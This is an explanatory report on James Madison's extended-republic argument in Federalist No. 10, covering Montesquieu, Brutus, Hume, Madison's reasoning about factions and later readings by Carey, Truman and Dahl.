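# Madison's extended-republic argument: do many factions prevent tyranny, and would a few suffice?

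## The quarrel over small and large republics in 1787

James Madison's extended-republic argument is that a large country with an elected government protects its citizens' rights better than a small one does, because it contains so many groups with different interests that an oppressive majority seldom forms. Madison, a Virginian who had helped write the United States Constitution and later became president, published the argument in 1787 in Federalist No. 10, one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. This report examines whether the argument is right and whether a few groups would do as well as many. The last part applies both questions to companies and governments whose power comes from artificial intelligence.

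### The doctrine that republics must be small

In 1787 most educated people believed, contrary to Madison, that self-government worked only in a small place. The political theorist Jacob Levy notes in *Beyond Publius* that the surviving republics of the time seemed to support this. San Marino, Geneva and Venice were tiny beside France or Britain, and the Netherlands and Switzerland were leagues of still smaller republics.

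The main authority for the doctrine that republics must be small was the French magistrate Montesquieu, in *Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Levy divides Montesquieu's reasoning into parts about motives, knowledge and armies. A large country breeds large fortunes and widely different private interests, so its citizens grow less willing to put the common good ahead of their own, and Montesquieu thought republics depended on that willingness. Even a public-spirited citizen would struggle to say what is good for a country of seaports and mountain villages, whereas in a small republic the public interest is "more obvious, better understood, and more within the reach of every citizen". A large state also needs large armies stationed far from home, whose soldiers come to feel more loyalty to their general than to the republic. The Roman republic had ended with Caesar and the English Commonwealth with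 Cromwell. Levy remarks that modern readers tend to forget the argument about armies, though it worried people a good deal at the time.

Montesquieu thought both small and large republics were in danger, since a foreign army destroys the small one and an "internal imperfection" ruins the large one. His solution was the confederate republic, in which several small republics pool their defence but continue to govern themselves. This idea mattered in America because the thirteen states already had a loose union of roughly this kind under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation.

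The doctrine had something like textbook status. Most of the main article on republics in the French *Encyclopédie* consisted of excerpts from Montesquieu, including nearly all of his chapter on size. In *Americanus III*, published in the New York *Daily Advertiser* on November 30, 1787, Americanus, a supporter of the new Constitution, denied the maxim, conceded that some readers might find this "an unpardonable piece of temerity", and then tried to show that Montesquieu had meant something else by "republic".

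### Brutus against the Constitution

The Philadelphia convention finished drafting the Constitution in September 1787, and nine of the thirteen states had to ratify it. Its opponents, the Antifederalists, drew heavily on Montesquieu. *Brutus, no. 1*, which a New Yorker published under the pseudonym Brutus in the *New York Journal* on October 18, 1787, gave the fullest version of their argument that the country was too large for a single republic.

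If the Constitution merely improved a confederation, Montesquieu's exception for confederations would cover it. Brutus therefore argued that the Constitution would in time dissolve the states into one consolidated government. He pointed to the clause letting Congress pass all laws "necessary and proper" to its powers, the clause making federal law supreme, and the reach of the federal courts.

Brutus quoted Montesquieu and added that the Greek and Roman republics were small, and that their free governments turned into tyrannies when they conquered large territories. Much of his own reasoning concerned representation. The country held nearly three million people and could hold more than ten times as many, and he argued that legislators who knew the minds of so many people would have to be too numerous to do business. He also held that the "manners, sentiments, and interests" of a republic's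 people should be similar. The states differed in climate, products, laws and habits, so he expected their representatives to spend their time fighting one another.

Brutus also argued that a large republic would not have its citizens' trust. A free government, on his account, has no standing army to enforce its laws and relies on citizens to help the magistrate. People do this for rulers they know and can remove. In a country the size of the United States, they would know almost none of their rulers, suspect all of them, and stop supporting the laws, so the government would have to rule "at the point of the bayonet". They also could not easily replace their representatives at an election, because "the people in Georgia and New-Hampshire would not know one another's mind" and so could not act together.

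That last remark bears most directly on Madison. Five weeks before Madison praised distance for keeping an unjust majority from combining, Brutus pointed out that it also keeps the governed from combining against bad rulers. "Concert" was the usual word for people discovering that they share an aim and acting on it together, and the kind Brutus feared losing may be called defensive concert.

Alexander Hamilton, the New York lawyer who organised the Federalist essays, attacked a weak spot in Brutus's case in No. 9. Montesquieu had in mind territories much smaller than most of the American states, so anyone who followed his doctrine strictly would have to break up Virginia and New York as well as reject the Union. Hamilton also wrote that one advance of the modern science of politics was the "enlargement of the orbit" of republics, a phrase that *Federalism and David Hume's Perfect Commonwealth*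 (2009) connects with federalism. Levy thinks the Federalists were partly cheating here. If the states were already too big to be Montesquieu's small, virtuous republics, then his praise for confederations of such republics did not cover a union of the states, though Hamilton wanted it to. That seems right to me as a reading of Montesquieu, but it doesn't help Brutus, who was defending the same oversized states.

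### What alarmed Madison in the states

Madison's argument about size began with the failings of small republics. The states were small republics, at least compared with the Union, and he thought they were treating some of their citizens badly.

After the Revolutionary War, many farmers owed debts and taxes payable in coin, which was scarce. State legislatures that answered to these voters tried to relieve them. Seven states issued paper money in 1785 and 1786, and some passed laws that delayed the collection of debts. Rhode Island went furthest by fining creditors who refused its paper at face value, so someone who had lent coin could be repaid in notes worth a fraction of the loan. Madison was troubled that all of this happened lawfully and by majority vote. In *Federalist 10*, he describes a law on private debts as a lawsuit in which the creditors and debtors are both the parties and the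 judges, so the larger side wins. He thought taxation offered the same temptation, because a majority keeps every shilling it shifts onto the minority.

In Massachusetts the legislature refused to issue paper money and kept taxes high, and in 1786 indebted farmers there took up arms in Shays' Rebellion. Madison lists "a rage for paper money" and "an abolition of debts" among "improper or wicked" projects, but the debtors would have disagreed. Much of his argument's appeal depends on whether the reader agrees that such laws were oppression rather than relief, and anyone testing the argument on historical cases has to make the same judgment.

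Madison's example from religion was harder to dispute. Several state constitutions reserved public office for Protestants, and in Virginia he had fought Patrick Henry's bill to pay teachers of Christianity with public funds. A denomination with enough votes could violate other people's freedom of conscience, as debtors had violated contracts.

In April 1787, a month before the convention met, Madison wrote up these complaints in a memorandum, "Vices of the Political System of the United States", which already contained his remedy. A larger society, he wrote, breaks into "a greater variety of interests, of pursuits, of passions, which check each other". That same month he told George Washington that he also wanted a national veto over state laws, so that a disinterested umpire could settle disputes between passions and interests within a state. The convention rejected the veto, so Madison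 had to rely more on size in No. 10 than he had in his own plan.

### Hume's large republic

The respected Scottish philosopher David Hume had already said that the doctrine was wrong. His 1752 essay "Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth", included in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, sets out a constitution for a country the size of Great Britain and Ireland. Hume divides the country into 100 counties of 100 parishes each. Men with some property meet in each parish and elect one representative, 10,000 in all. Each county's 100 representatives then choose ten magistrates and one senator from among themselves. The 100 senators run the government and debate new laws, and the representatives vote on those laws county by county, without all meeting in one place.

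The last provision rests on Hume's view that in a large assembly, one member's absurd idea spreads from neighbour to neighbour until everyone holds it. He thought that dividing the assembly into separate rooms would stop this, and that even people of middling sense would then mostly reach sensible decisions.

Hume ends the essay by attacking the "common opinion" that only a city or a small territory can be a republic. He grants that a large republic is harder to found, because people in distant provinces do not easily agree on a plan of free government, though they easily unite in reverence for one popular man, who may then make himself king. A republic can be started much more easily in a city, where citizens live close together and are more nearly equal in property. Once the republic exists, however, that closeness becomes a weakness, since any popular passion spreads through the whole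 city at once. In a large and well-designed republic, "the parts are so distant and remote" that intrigue, prejudice or passion can hardly rush them into measures against the public interest.

Hume still agreed with Montesquieu in part. He calls a small commonwealth the happiest government in the world "within itself", though a stronger neighbour can conquer it, and he expects extensive conquests to ruin any free government. Levy concludes that Hume's overall position was closer to Montesquieu's than that famous page suggests.

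### Did Madison get it from Hume?

The historian Douglass Adair (1957) argued in *That Politics May Be Reduced to a Science* that Madison found the basic idea for his remedy on the closing page of Hume's essay, and that the wording of No. 10 shows traces of his reading. The best-known trace is the word "aliment", an uncommon term for food that Hume had also used, in Madison's line "Liberty is to faction what air is to fire, an aliment". An article in the online magazine The Federalist (2019) discusses the parallel. The resemblance between the two men's arguments about distance is much stronger evidence than one shared word.

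Some evidence outside the text also supports the view that Madison borrowed from Hume. John Witherspoon, Madison's teacher at Princeton, included Hume's essays on the extra reading list he gave his students. Other Americans were using Hume for the same purpose. Ryu Susato's *Hume as an Ami de la Liberté* (2014) cites Jonathan Jackson, a member of the Continental Congress, who argued in 1788 that large countries could be better governed than small ones and named Hume as his "one great authority". Jackson's book cannot show what Madison had read, but it makes the borrowing easy to believe.

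Later historians mostly accept that Hume influenced Madison but disagree about how much. In *Beyond Hume* (2026), Aaron Zubia rejects as unfounded Adair's picture of Madison writing with Hume's *Essays* open on the desk. Madison also called Hume "a bungling lawyer" (National Constitution Center, *David Hume and the Ideas That Shaped America*, 2024). Zubia mainly argues that Madison took his view of human nature from Witherspoon and the Scottish philosophers Francis Hutcheson and Thomas Reid, all of whom opposed Hume's scepticism about reason. On this reading, Madison relied first on wise representatives pursuing the common good, and only secondarily on the clash of interests. Zubia quotes Madison mocking the idea of creating extra parties so that they can check one another, which Madison compared to promoting new vices to counteract the old. Zubia still grants that Madison seems to have learned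 the uses of faction partly from Hume, so the dispute is about Madison's outlook as a whole and leaves the case for Hume's influence on his argument about the size of republics more or less intact.

The idea that a sheer variety of interests protects people, the part of the argument that depends on their number, looks to be largely Madison's own. Levy credits Hume with the insight that a large state's many interests might balance one another, but the closing page of Hume's essay relies on distance and on elections in stages. Where the essay discusses opposed interests, it mostly relies on institutions to manage them, such as a court of defeated candidates who watch over the senate.

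### No. 10 and its terms

Federalist No. 10 appeared in the New York *Daily Advertiser* on November 22, 1787, under the name Publius, which Madison shared with Hamilton and John Jay. Two other New York papers reprinted it within two days. Few papers elsewhere reprinted it, and the essay became famous only in the twentieth century, after the historian Charles Beard made it central to his economic interpretation of the Constitution in 1913.

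Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens who share a passion or an interest that is "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the community. A trade association or a church is a faction only if what it wants would wrong other people or damage the whole community. This makes factions hard to count, since one must first decide who is in the wrong, and Madison switches to the looser phrase "parties and interests" when he talks about their number.

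A majority faction, one that includes more than half the citizens, can oppress the rest by lawful vote. Madison worried less about minority factions because he expected the majority to vote them down, though he admitted that one might "clog the administration" or "convulse the society" in the meantime.

Madison defines a pure democracy as a small society whose citizens meet and govern in person, and a republic as a government run by elected representatives. Montesquieu had used "republic" more broadly, to include the ancient cities where citizens assembled to make their own laws. The narrower definition helped Madison's side, because if only a pure democracy needs everyone in one place, the old maxim about small territory applies only to democracies, and republics can be large. Levy observes that someone like Rousseau, for whom citizens had to take part in person and pursue the common good,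 would have said that Madison was giving up republicanism.

An extended republic is a representative government over a large territory and population with many different interests. Madison thought its size should fall between two extremes. A representative with too many voters would lose touch with local circumstances, while one with too few would serve local interests and be unfit to pursue national ones.

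## Madison's argument, step by step

Madison presented three versions of his argument before Federalist No. 10, in the "Vices" memorandum of April 1787, a speech to the Philadelphia convention on June 6, and a letter to Thomas Jefferson on October 24. No. 10 came out four weeks later, and he restated its main point in Federalist No. 51 on February 6, 1788. Hamilton also claimed to have written No. 51, but Rakove and Sheehan report in *The Cambridge Companion to The Federalist* that nearly all scholars now credit Madison with the disputed essays.

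The five texts agree on the main line of reasoning. They differ in their qualifications, and the private papers contain more of these than the newspaper essays do. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Any free society contains factions, because their causes lie in human nature and in unequal property.
2. In a republic the majority has the last word.
3. A minority faction therefore loses the vote, but a majority faction wins it and can oppress the rest by law.
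4. Prudence, reputation and religion do not reliably stop a majority that has an unjust aim.
5. The other citizens are therefore safe only if unjust aims seldom attract a majority, or if a majority that has one cannot act on it.
6. A larger republic contains more different interests, so an unjust aim attracts a majority less often.
7. In a larger republic, people who share an unjust aim also find it harder to discover one another and act together.
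8. A larger republic is therefore safer, up to some limit.

### Causes that nobody can remove

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison considered two ways of removing the causes of faction. A government could abolish liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or it could give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impossible. People reason imperfectly and self-love biases their reasoning, so they will disagree for as long as they are free to. They also differ in their ability to acquire property. When a government protects those abilities, property becomes unequal, and landowners, manufacturers, merchants and lenders then want different laws. He added that people with no serious reason to quarrel will still quarrel over frivolous differences.

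In his letter to Jefferson, Madison made a concession to his opponents that he left out of his newspaper essays. If the citizens of a small republic all had the same interests and feelings, he wrote, the case for small republics would be conclusive. The majority's interest would also be the minority's, and people would vote only on their opinions about the common good, which are easiest to collect in a small society. Madison's disagreement with Brutus was therefore partly about facts, since he thought no civilised society had ever had so uniform a people.

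### Why a majority does not restrain itself

No. 10 has only a few lines on why an unjust majority would not restrain itself. Madison had gone through the possible motives for restraint one at a time in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. Prudence ought to be enough, since members of the majority also benefit from a just and stable society, but he thought experience showed that people ignored this. He was more sarcastic in the letter, where he wrote that individuals forget that honesty is the best policy, while majorities with public authority reverse the maxim and treat whatever is politic as honest.

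He thought concern for reputation failed because each member of a crowd bears only a small share of the blame, and most of the people assigning it belong to the majority themselves. He doubted that a Rhode Island assemblyman voting for paper money had ever wondered how it would look in France or Holland, or even in Massachusetts. On religion, he observed that assembly members who had sworn oaths joined without remorse in acts that each would have refused alone. Religious enthusiasm is stronger but temporary, and religion can also motivate persecution.

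In *Federalist No. 63* (1788), Madison applied the point about reputation to his defense of the Senate. He argued that members of a body each feel a noticeable share of the praise and blame for what it does only if the body is small or long-serving. Large numbers therefore make it harder for people to combine to oppress others, but they also make those who do combine less ashamed of the result.

Madison's historical evidence for this was broad but only loosely matched to the claim. In his convention speech of June 6, 1787, he cited the rich and poor of Greece and Rome, the Roman and Athenian treatment of provinces, and Britain's treatment of America. He also told delegates, many of them slaveholders like himself, that a "mere distinction of colour" had become the basis for the most oppressive dominion in history. These examples support the view that groups with power over others abuse it.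 They are weaker evidence about majorities in particular, since the citizens of Rome were a small minority of the people they ruled.

### Two people against a third

Madison's simplest illustration is a society of three people. In "Vices" he supposes that each person's interest depends on the votes of the others, and that two of them have an interest opposed to the rights of the third. In the letter he lets the two act from enmity as well as interest, and concludes that the third person's rights could not safely be left to a majority of the three.

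He then asks whether 2,000 people would be less likely to oppress 1,000, or 200,000 to oppress 100,000, and answers no, since the division is still two to one. A larger population therefore gives the weaker side no extra protection if it splits the same way. Madison states in "Vices" that a larger sphere does not weaken the pull of a common interest on a majority that feels one. Size helps only if the larger society splits into many interests that each fall well short of half, or if its members have trouble combining.

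The illustration also starts with two people who already want the same thing. If three neighbours instead have unrelated aims, two of them can still agree to help each other take what they want from the third, without any common passion. Adding more neighbours with more varied aims would not obviously prevent such bargains, because several small groups that want unrelated things can add up to a majority. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison does extend his claim to coalitions, saying that a majority in the United States could seldom combine on principles other than justice and the general good. But his reasons are about people who share a motive. Public-choice economists later worked on this gap in the argument.

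### The two mechanisms

In the June speech, Madison listed two effects of a larger republic. First, a majority is less likely to have, at the same moment, an interest separate from that of the whole society or of the minority. Second, if it does have such an interest, its members are less likely to unite to pursue it.

The first effect depends on how many interests a society has and how large each is. Madison argues in No. 10 that a smaller society probably has fewer parties, and that with fewer parties, one more often includes a majority. Formal models can estimate how quickly the danger falls as interests multiply. In No. 51, Madison relies mainly on this effect and compares it to religious freedom, which he thought was secure where there were many sects because no sect could outnumber the others.

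He then says that the number of interests "may be presumed" to depend on the size of the country and its population. This was reasonable for the thirteen states, which ran from New England fishing ports to Southern plantations, but it can fail. A huge plain settled by indebted wheat farmers would have few interests, while a small port city could have many. The first mechanism therefore depends on the variety of interests, and size is only a rough guide to that variety.

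The second effect depends on distance, communication and the number of people who have to cooperate. People who want to cancel debts must learn that enough others want the same, and then agree on what to do. They could learn this in an evening in a town, but across the Union of 1787, where letters took weeks, they might never find out that they were a majority. Madison adds in No. 10 that people who know their purpose is dishonourable distrust one another, and that this distrust grows with the number whose help they need.

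The argument about distrust matters because it is the only part of the two mechanisms that distinguishes bad majorities from good ones, since distance slows down both. But it is hard to reconcile with what Madison says about motives. He had just argued that people in a crowd lose their scruples, and now he needs them to be conscious of doing wrong. The political scientist George Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, also doubts that guilt would slow down Madison's factions, and thinks that plain suspicion between groups with different interests is a more dependable obstacle. For example, farmers who sincerely believed that paper money was fair relief had nothing to hide, so the distrust that hampers conspirators would not have hampered them.

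Alexander Hamilton heard the argument in Philadelphia and recorded one of the best early objections to it in his private notes. The notes are undated, but the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* places them with the debate of June 6. Hamilton found "truth in both these principles" but thought they proved less than Madison supposed. He wrote that an elected assembly "will meet in one room" even if its members come from half the globe, and that it will then have the passions of any popular assembly. Representation therefore undoes some of what distance achieves, because a majority of legislators can easily find one another. Hamilton also expected delegates to divide into eastern, middle and southern states, or commercial and non-commercial ones, and he thought a demand for paper money could easily spread through a whole region. He did not publish the objection when he and Madison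 wrote together as Publius a few months later.

Madison also claimed that a large republic would elect better representatives. An assembly needs enough members to prevent a small clique from running it and few enough to avoid a mob, so it does not grow in proportion to the population. A large country therefore has more good candidates for each seat, and a dishonest candidate has more voters to deceive or bribe. In "Vices" he calls better elections an "auxiliary" aim, and the two mechanisms do not depend on them. Carey compares the claim to a school with 5,000 pupils, which can field a better football team than one with 500 but may have a coach who picks the wrong players. Madison recognized the problem, writing in "Vices" that most people seek office out of ambition or personal interest and admitting in No. 10 that men of "sinister designs" might win elections and then betray the voters.

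### The mean extent

Madison wrote to Jefferson that the doctrine holds only within a sphere "of a mean extent", a limit he did not repeat in No. 10. He thought oppressors could combine too easily against the weaker party in a republic that was too small, while citizens in one that was too large might find "a defensive concert" too difficult against oppression by the people who run the government.

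Brutus had made this objection in a New York newspaper six days before Madison wrote to Jefferson from New York, but it is unclear whether Madison had read him by then. Distance hinders citizens more than their rulers, because the rulers are few and already work together. A large territory therefore helps protect against a scattered majority but makes it harder for citizens to resist a dangerous government.

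The mean that No. 10 mentions concerns how many voters each representative should have. In No. 51 Madison writes that a larger society is better able to govern itself "provided it lie within a practicable sphere", and immediately adds that a federal system can extend this sphere very far. New York had not yet ratified, and he had little reason to dwell on his opponents' best argument. He touches on it in No. 63, where he concedes that people spread over a large region may remain longer under the influence of falsehoods spread by interested men. He concludes that a large territory does not remove the need for other precautions, such as a senate.

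Madison never said how to tell when a republic had grown past the right size. This makes the full theory harder to refute than the newspaper version, because if a large state's government oppresses its people, a defender can always answer that the state was too large. A fair test has to assess separately how easily majorities combine and how easily citizens resist, instead of comparing big countries with small ones.

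### A third that conquers two thirds

In No. 10 Madison equates numbers with power. He writes of "the most numerous party, or, in other words, the most powerful faction", and his claim that minority factions will be outvoted depends on that equation. Seven months earlier, in the sixth item of "Vices", he had denied that it always holds. Republican theory, he wrote, treats right and power as the same thing because it places both in the majority, but experience shows that a minority may be stronger when the parties resort to force.

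Madison gave three reasons why a minority might defeat a majority by force. If the minority includes the people with military skill and habits and those with great wealth, "one third only may conquer the remaining two thirds". A third of the voters may also become a majority of the fighters by recruiting men too poor to vote. Finally, he thought slavery made the theory "still more fallacious", though he did not explain why in the memorandum.

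He repeated most of this publicly in *The Federalist 43*, in January 1788, two months after No. 10. He argued that a smaller party might have more money, better officers, secret foreign help or a more compact position. He wrote that nothing could be more fanciful than to predict the winner of a trial of force from a census or an election. He also explained the remark about slavery, saying in guarded language that people whom the states held down in peacetime might, in a civil war, give the advantage to whichever side they joined.

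The two positions are compatible if one reads No. 10 closely. Madison says there that a minority faction cannot carry out its violence under the forms of the Constitution, but he leaves open what it could do by breaking them. His protection against minority factions therefore lasts only as long as votes settle the contest. Once money or weapons settle it, the number of interests in the country no longer protects against them. No. 43 offers a different remedy, in which the Union would send help and the other states, "not heated by the local flame", would act as umpires. Madison admitted that no constitution could provide a cure for an insurrection in every state at once with superior force behind it, and he thought such an event fortunately improbable.

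### A government that is neutral and also under control

In both "Vices" and the letter, Madison says he wanted a government neutral enough between the parts of society to stop one part from invading another's rights, and controlled enough that it could not develop an interest against the whole. An absolute monarch may be fairly neutral between his subjects but can sacrifice all of them to his own ambition or greed. The people control the government of a small republic, but it is not neutral, because it belongs to whichever part of them is the majority. Madison hoped that a large republic would combine the monarch's neutrality with the small republic's dependence on its citizens.

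In the October letter to Jefferson, Madison makes the extended-republic argument while defending the national veto over state laws, which the convention had rejected. He expected Jefferson to ask why private rights would be safer with the general government than with the states, when a majority ruled in both, and the argument about size was his answer. He thought bans on particular abuses, such as paper money, were not enough, because a legislature set on injustice can always find another way to do it. He also did not want to rely on courts, since a person wronged by a state might be unable to afford an appeal.

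Without the veto, the argument has a gap that readers of No. 10 may miss. A large union makes it harder for a national majority to oppress people through national laws. It does not stop a majority inside Rhode Island or Virginia from oppressing people through state laws, unless the national government can step in. Madison had begun with those state laws. The Constitution forbade the states to issue paper money or impair contracts, but he told Jefferson that such restraints were "short of the mark".

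Four conditions have to hold for the whole argument to work, and Madison states or implies each of them somewhere in the five texts.

- **Varied and independent interests.** The country must contain many of them, and they must not line up behind one another. If debtors, southerners, planters and members of one church are all the same people, they make one interest instead of four.
- **Costly concert.** People with an unjust aim must find it hard to discover one another and cooperate, while citizens who need to resist their government must still be able to.
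- **Power in proportion to numbers.** A group with a third of the people must have roughly a third of the power, or the majority cannot be relied on to defeat it.
- **A neutral but controlled government.** Those who govern must not belong to one faction, and must still depend on the citizens.

Madison saw the first condition come under threat during the dispute of 1819 and 1820 over admitting Missouri as a slave state. He wrote that parties strengthen the Union when their members are mixed together throughout the country. But if parties came to match geographical boundaries and other permanent differences, he asked, what would keep such masses from colliding? Greg Weiner (2013) quotes the passage in *James Madison and the Legitimacy of Majority Factions*. Hamilton had predicted something similar in his notes more than thirty years earlier.

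### Preventing a majority and checking a rival

In No. 10, Madison mostly describes unjust majorities failing to form, because too few people want the same unjust thing or because those who do cannot get together. This is more passive than factions checking one another, which is how people often summarise the argument, though Madison did use similar words in "Vices". A Virginia creditor is safe from a national law cancelling debts partly because New England fishermen have no interest in one, even if they know nothing about him.

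Active checking demands more of a faction, which has to notice what a rival is doing, have some means of stopping it, and think the effort worthwhile. In No. 51, Madison arranges for this only among public officials. His sentence about making ambition counteract ambition refers to the legislature, the executive and the courts. Each department gets legal powers, such as the president's veto, and its members get personal reasons to use them. Later in the essay he turns from guarding society against its rulers to guarding one part of society against another, and only then brings in the multitude of interests. He does not give these groups similar powers or incentives.

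Prevention can work even if every faction is selfish and ignores the others, as long as no unjust aim attracts a majority. Checking can work with only two or three factions if each is strong and alert, and can fail with hundreds if none tries to restrain the others. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the other. For example, a study that found that varied societies seldom produce oppressive majorities would not show that a few powerful groups restrain each other.

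Madison does need the majority to actively resist minority factions, which he expects it to defeat "by regular vote". To do that, the majority has to notice the danger and act together, which the country's size makes hard. Rakove and Sheehan say No. 10 is easy to criticise on this point, because where there are many factions a special interest may lobby successfully while the majority, if there is one, stays inactive. Madison could reply that an honest majority isn't slowed by having something to hide and that its representatives already meet in Congress. That is a fair reply up to a point, but voters must first care enough to push their representatives, and a small group with a lot at stake usually cares more than a large public with little at stake.

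### If a majority faction forms anyway

Madison wrote that unjust majorities would "seldom" form, which implies that they sometimes would. Weiner argues that in those cases Madison sided with the majority, though many readers assume he would have put the minority's rights first. On this reading, Madison thought a factious majority could be unjust and still be entitled to rule, and No. 10 only describes conditions in which such majorities are rare, without denying that entitlement.

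Weiner distinguishes Madison's method for making decisions, majority rule, from his standards for judging them, which included respect for rights. A decision can fail those standards and still bind people who accepted the method. In 1790 Madison told Jefferson that the majority's right to bind the minority comes from a compact "founded on conveniency", not from a law of nature, and that people who grow up in a society tacitly accept the compact. In No. 51 he also rejects the main alternative, a power independent of society such as a hereditary ruler, because it might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

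Weiner's test case is the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which admitted Missouri as a slave state and banned slavery from most of the remaining Louisiana Territory. Madison apparently thought the ban violated southern slaveholders' property rights and that the northern majority was therefore acting as a faction. Yet he wrote that nothing within the Constitution could control a Congress with the majority behind it except "sound arguments and conciliatory expostulations". Around 1821 he made the same point in an allegory about a married couple, Jonathan and Mary Bull, in which Mary, who represents the South, protests unfair treatment and then promises to abide by the result. An oppressed minority that failed to persuade the majority could only endure its treatment or resort to revolution.

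The case is good evidence about Madison's view of legitimacy, because he disliked the policy and accepted it anyway. It is also uncomfortable, because his account treats the slaveholders as the wronged minority and does not treat the enslaved people, who had far more to complain of, as a party with rights. Weiner acknowledges this but leaves it aside.

Weiner is less persuasive on the proposed national veto over state laws. He explains it as protecting national majorities against encroachment by the states, which was Madison's first reason in the letter to Jefferson. Madison's second reason was to protect individuals from unjust state laws, which meant overruling a majority within a state for the sake of its minority. Weiner's thesis can survive this, since a national majority would have controlled the veto, but it shows that Madison was willing to overrule some majorities rather than trust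 them to act justly. He had no comparable check on national majorities. If an unjust one formed and kept its resolve through the Senate and the president's veto, his theory left the minority only persuasion. The theory therefore depends heavily on the claim that such majorities would be rare.

### Carey's defence

Carey agrees that No. 10 gives nobody outside the majority the power to block it. Most of his essay is about the puzzle this creates, which is why only unjust majorities would fail when a large and varied country puts obstacles in the way of every majority. If the obstacles also stopped majorities with just aims, the government could do very little, which Madison did not want.

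Carey answers that a large republic produces what he calls an independent force. On most questions only a few interests have much at stake. The other legislators can hear both sides and decide as a jury would, and there are enough of them to determine the outcome. They may support a proposal that harms nobody's rights, but are harder to win over to one that robs a minority, because they gain nothing from it. Who is uninvolved changes with the subject, so legislators arguing over fishing rights one month may be judging a land dispute the next. In a small republic nearly everybody has a stake or a neighbour with one, so few people are left to judge.

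Carey thinks that when a question involves everyone, Madison relied on one of two things happening. The whole country may have a common stake, as in a foreign attack, so that no part has a reason to oppress another. Or the country may split into many groups, as it would if each church wanted to be the official one, so that no proposal passes.

This is the most convincing available account of why justice should have an advantage in Madison's system. But Madison never describes such a jury, and Carey admits to transposing his thought. The best textual support is Madison's complaint in No. 10 that legislators are "advocates and parties" to the causes they decide. A large republic would reduce that problem if most legislators were not parties to most causes.

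The defence requires a government that does fairly little, a limitation Carey willingly accepts. If the government hands out benefits in every area of life, every group acquires something to protect, and legislators trade votes to keep their coalition together instead of judging proposals on their merits. Carey, a conservative, thinks this has been happening in the United States since the New Deal of the 1930s. One can agree that vote trading destroys neutrality without accepting all of his view of modern government. A democracy that does little may also leave a private group free to oppress people, a danger Carey hardly considers.

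It is also unclear whether the government Madison expected would have met Carey's condition. Madison called the regulation of competing economic interests the principal task of modern legislation, and his examples were debts, import restrictions and taxes. Almost every household has a stake in how the government divides the tax burden, so few neutral people would have been left to decide between the sides on one of the subjects that worried him most.

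## Pluralist readings of the argument

Carey hoped that most legislators would be bystanders in most disputes. The twentieth-century political scientists who made Federalist No. 10 a standard text mostly read it differently, as describing a country where nearly everyone belongs to some group and the groups restrain one another. Pluralism, as this view is called, holds that competition among many organised groups disperses power. Pluralists claimed Madison as their founder, though he had few followers in his own day.

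### An essay without an audience

Most of what historians know about Madison's theory comes from his own notes and papers, so the legal scholar Larry Kramer (1999), in *Madison's Audience*, looked for traces of it in what other people wrote. He concluded that it played "essentially no role" in shaping the Constitution or its ratification. According to *Madison's Futile Argument*, a summary of the article in The Wilson Quarterly, only George Washington knew of the theory before the Philadelphia convention. The delegates argued vigorously about other things but met Madison's new ideas with "silence and incomprehension". Most note-takers left them out or got them wrong, and Madison lost every proposal he based on them. He was a poor speaker with a weak voice. Kramer also thinks that people who pictured society as an organic whole, made up of a few orders or estates, had trouble following a theory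 that began with many competing interests.

Hamilton was one of the few who understood Madison's June 6 speech well enough to find a weak spot in the argument. The newspaper version did little better than the speech. It won few if any converts because hardly anybody read it, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Federalist #10 and #51* (2013).

This history doesn't count against Madison's argument, which could be right even if it persuaded no one. But it undermines the inference that the Constitution's long life vindicates No. 10, because that inference assumes the framers based the Constitution on the argument. Kramer also holds that Madison dropped the argument after ratification. That seems too strong, since in 1820 Madison was still worrying about what would happen if parties divided along geographic lines.

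In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913), the book that made Federalist No. 10 famous, Charles Beard argued that merchants, creditors and holders of public debt had promoted the Constitution to protect their property from the state legislatures. He drew on Madison's statement in No. 10 that unequal property was "the most common and durable source of factions", which he read as a theory that economic interests determine politics. This reading was one-sided, since Madison also listed religion, theories of government and attachment to rival leaders as sources of faction. In the 1950s the historians Robert Brown and Forrest McDonald showed that the delegates' holdings did not match their votes as Beard had claimed. By then political scientists were using the essay in their own way.

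### Truman's overlapping memberships

In *The Governmental Process* (1951), the political scientist David Truman tried to explain American government as the interaction of groups, and he credited Madison with seeing their importance. He defined an interest group as any set of people who share an attitude and make claims on other groups because of it. Unlike Madison's faction, such a group need not threaten anyone. This makes groups much easier to count, but the definition covers both a dairy cooperative and the Ku Klux Klan.

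Truman also thought a group's own members would often restrain it, because they belong to other groups too, whereas Madison expected other interests to outnumber a faction. Suppose a farmers' association demands a deep cut in school taxes. Members who have children at school or are married to teachers will object at the association's meeting, and the leaders must then soften the demand or lose those members. A few groups could restrain themselves this way if their memberships overlapped enough, while a thousand could fail to do so if each person's church, union, club and party all drew on the same kind of people.

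Truman's other safeguard was the potential group. Many people share beliefs about fair dealing, which he called the rules of the game, but have no organisation to defend them. He thought these people would organise if an organised group broke the rules badly enough, and that leaders who foresaw this would hold back. The claim is hard to test because the group that supposedly restrains leaders does not yet exist. It also assumes that people with a common interest will organise when they need to, which the economist Mancur Olson denied in 1965.

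### Dahl's complaint about tyranny

Robert Dahl, a pluralist political scientist at Yale, thought Madison's theory was poorly constructed. He criticized it in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956; expanded edition, 2013), though he admitted that this was a little unfair to a busy politician who was "writing and speaking for his time, not for the ages". Where Madison had left an assumption unstated, Dahl supplied the one that made the argument most coherent.

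The rebuilt theory starts from the claim that any individual or group, whether a majority or a minority, will tyrannise over others unless external checks restrain it. An external check is a reward or penalty, or the expectation of one, that comes from somebody else. Madison supported the claim with examples from ancient history and with the pessimistic view that people pursue power as far as they can.

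The theory then needs a definition of tyranny. In No. 47 Madison defined it as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands. Dahl objected that under this definition, separating the powers prevents tyranny by definition, whatever happens to anybody's rights. He preferred to define tyranny as "every severe deprivation of a natural right", which makes the claim that accumulated powers lead to tyranny a prediction that could be wrong. For example, a British cabinet with a firm majority in Parliament controls both the making and the execution of laws, and one can ask whether Britons have lost their rights as a result.

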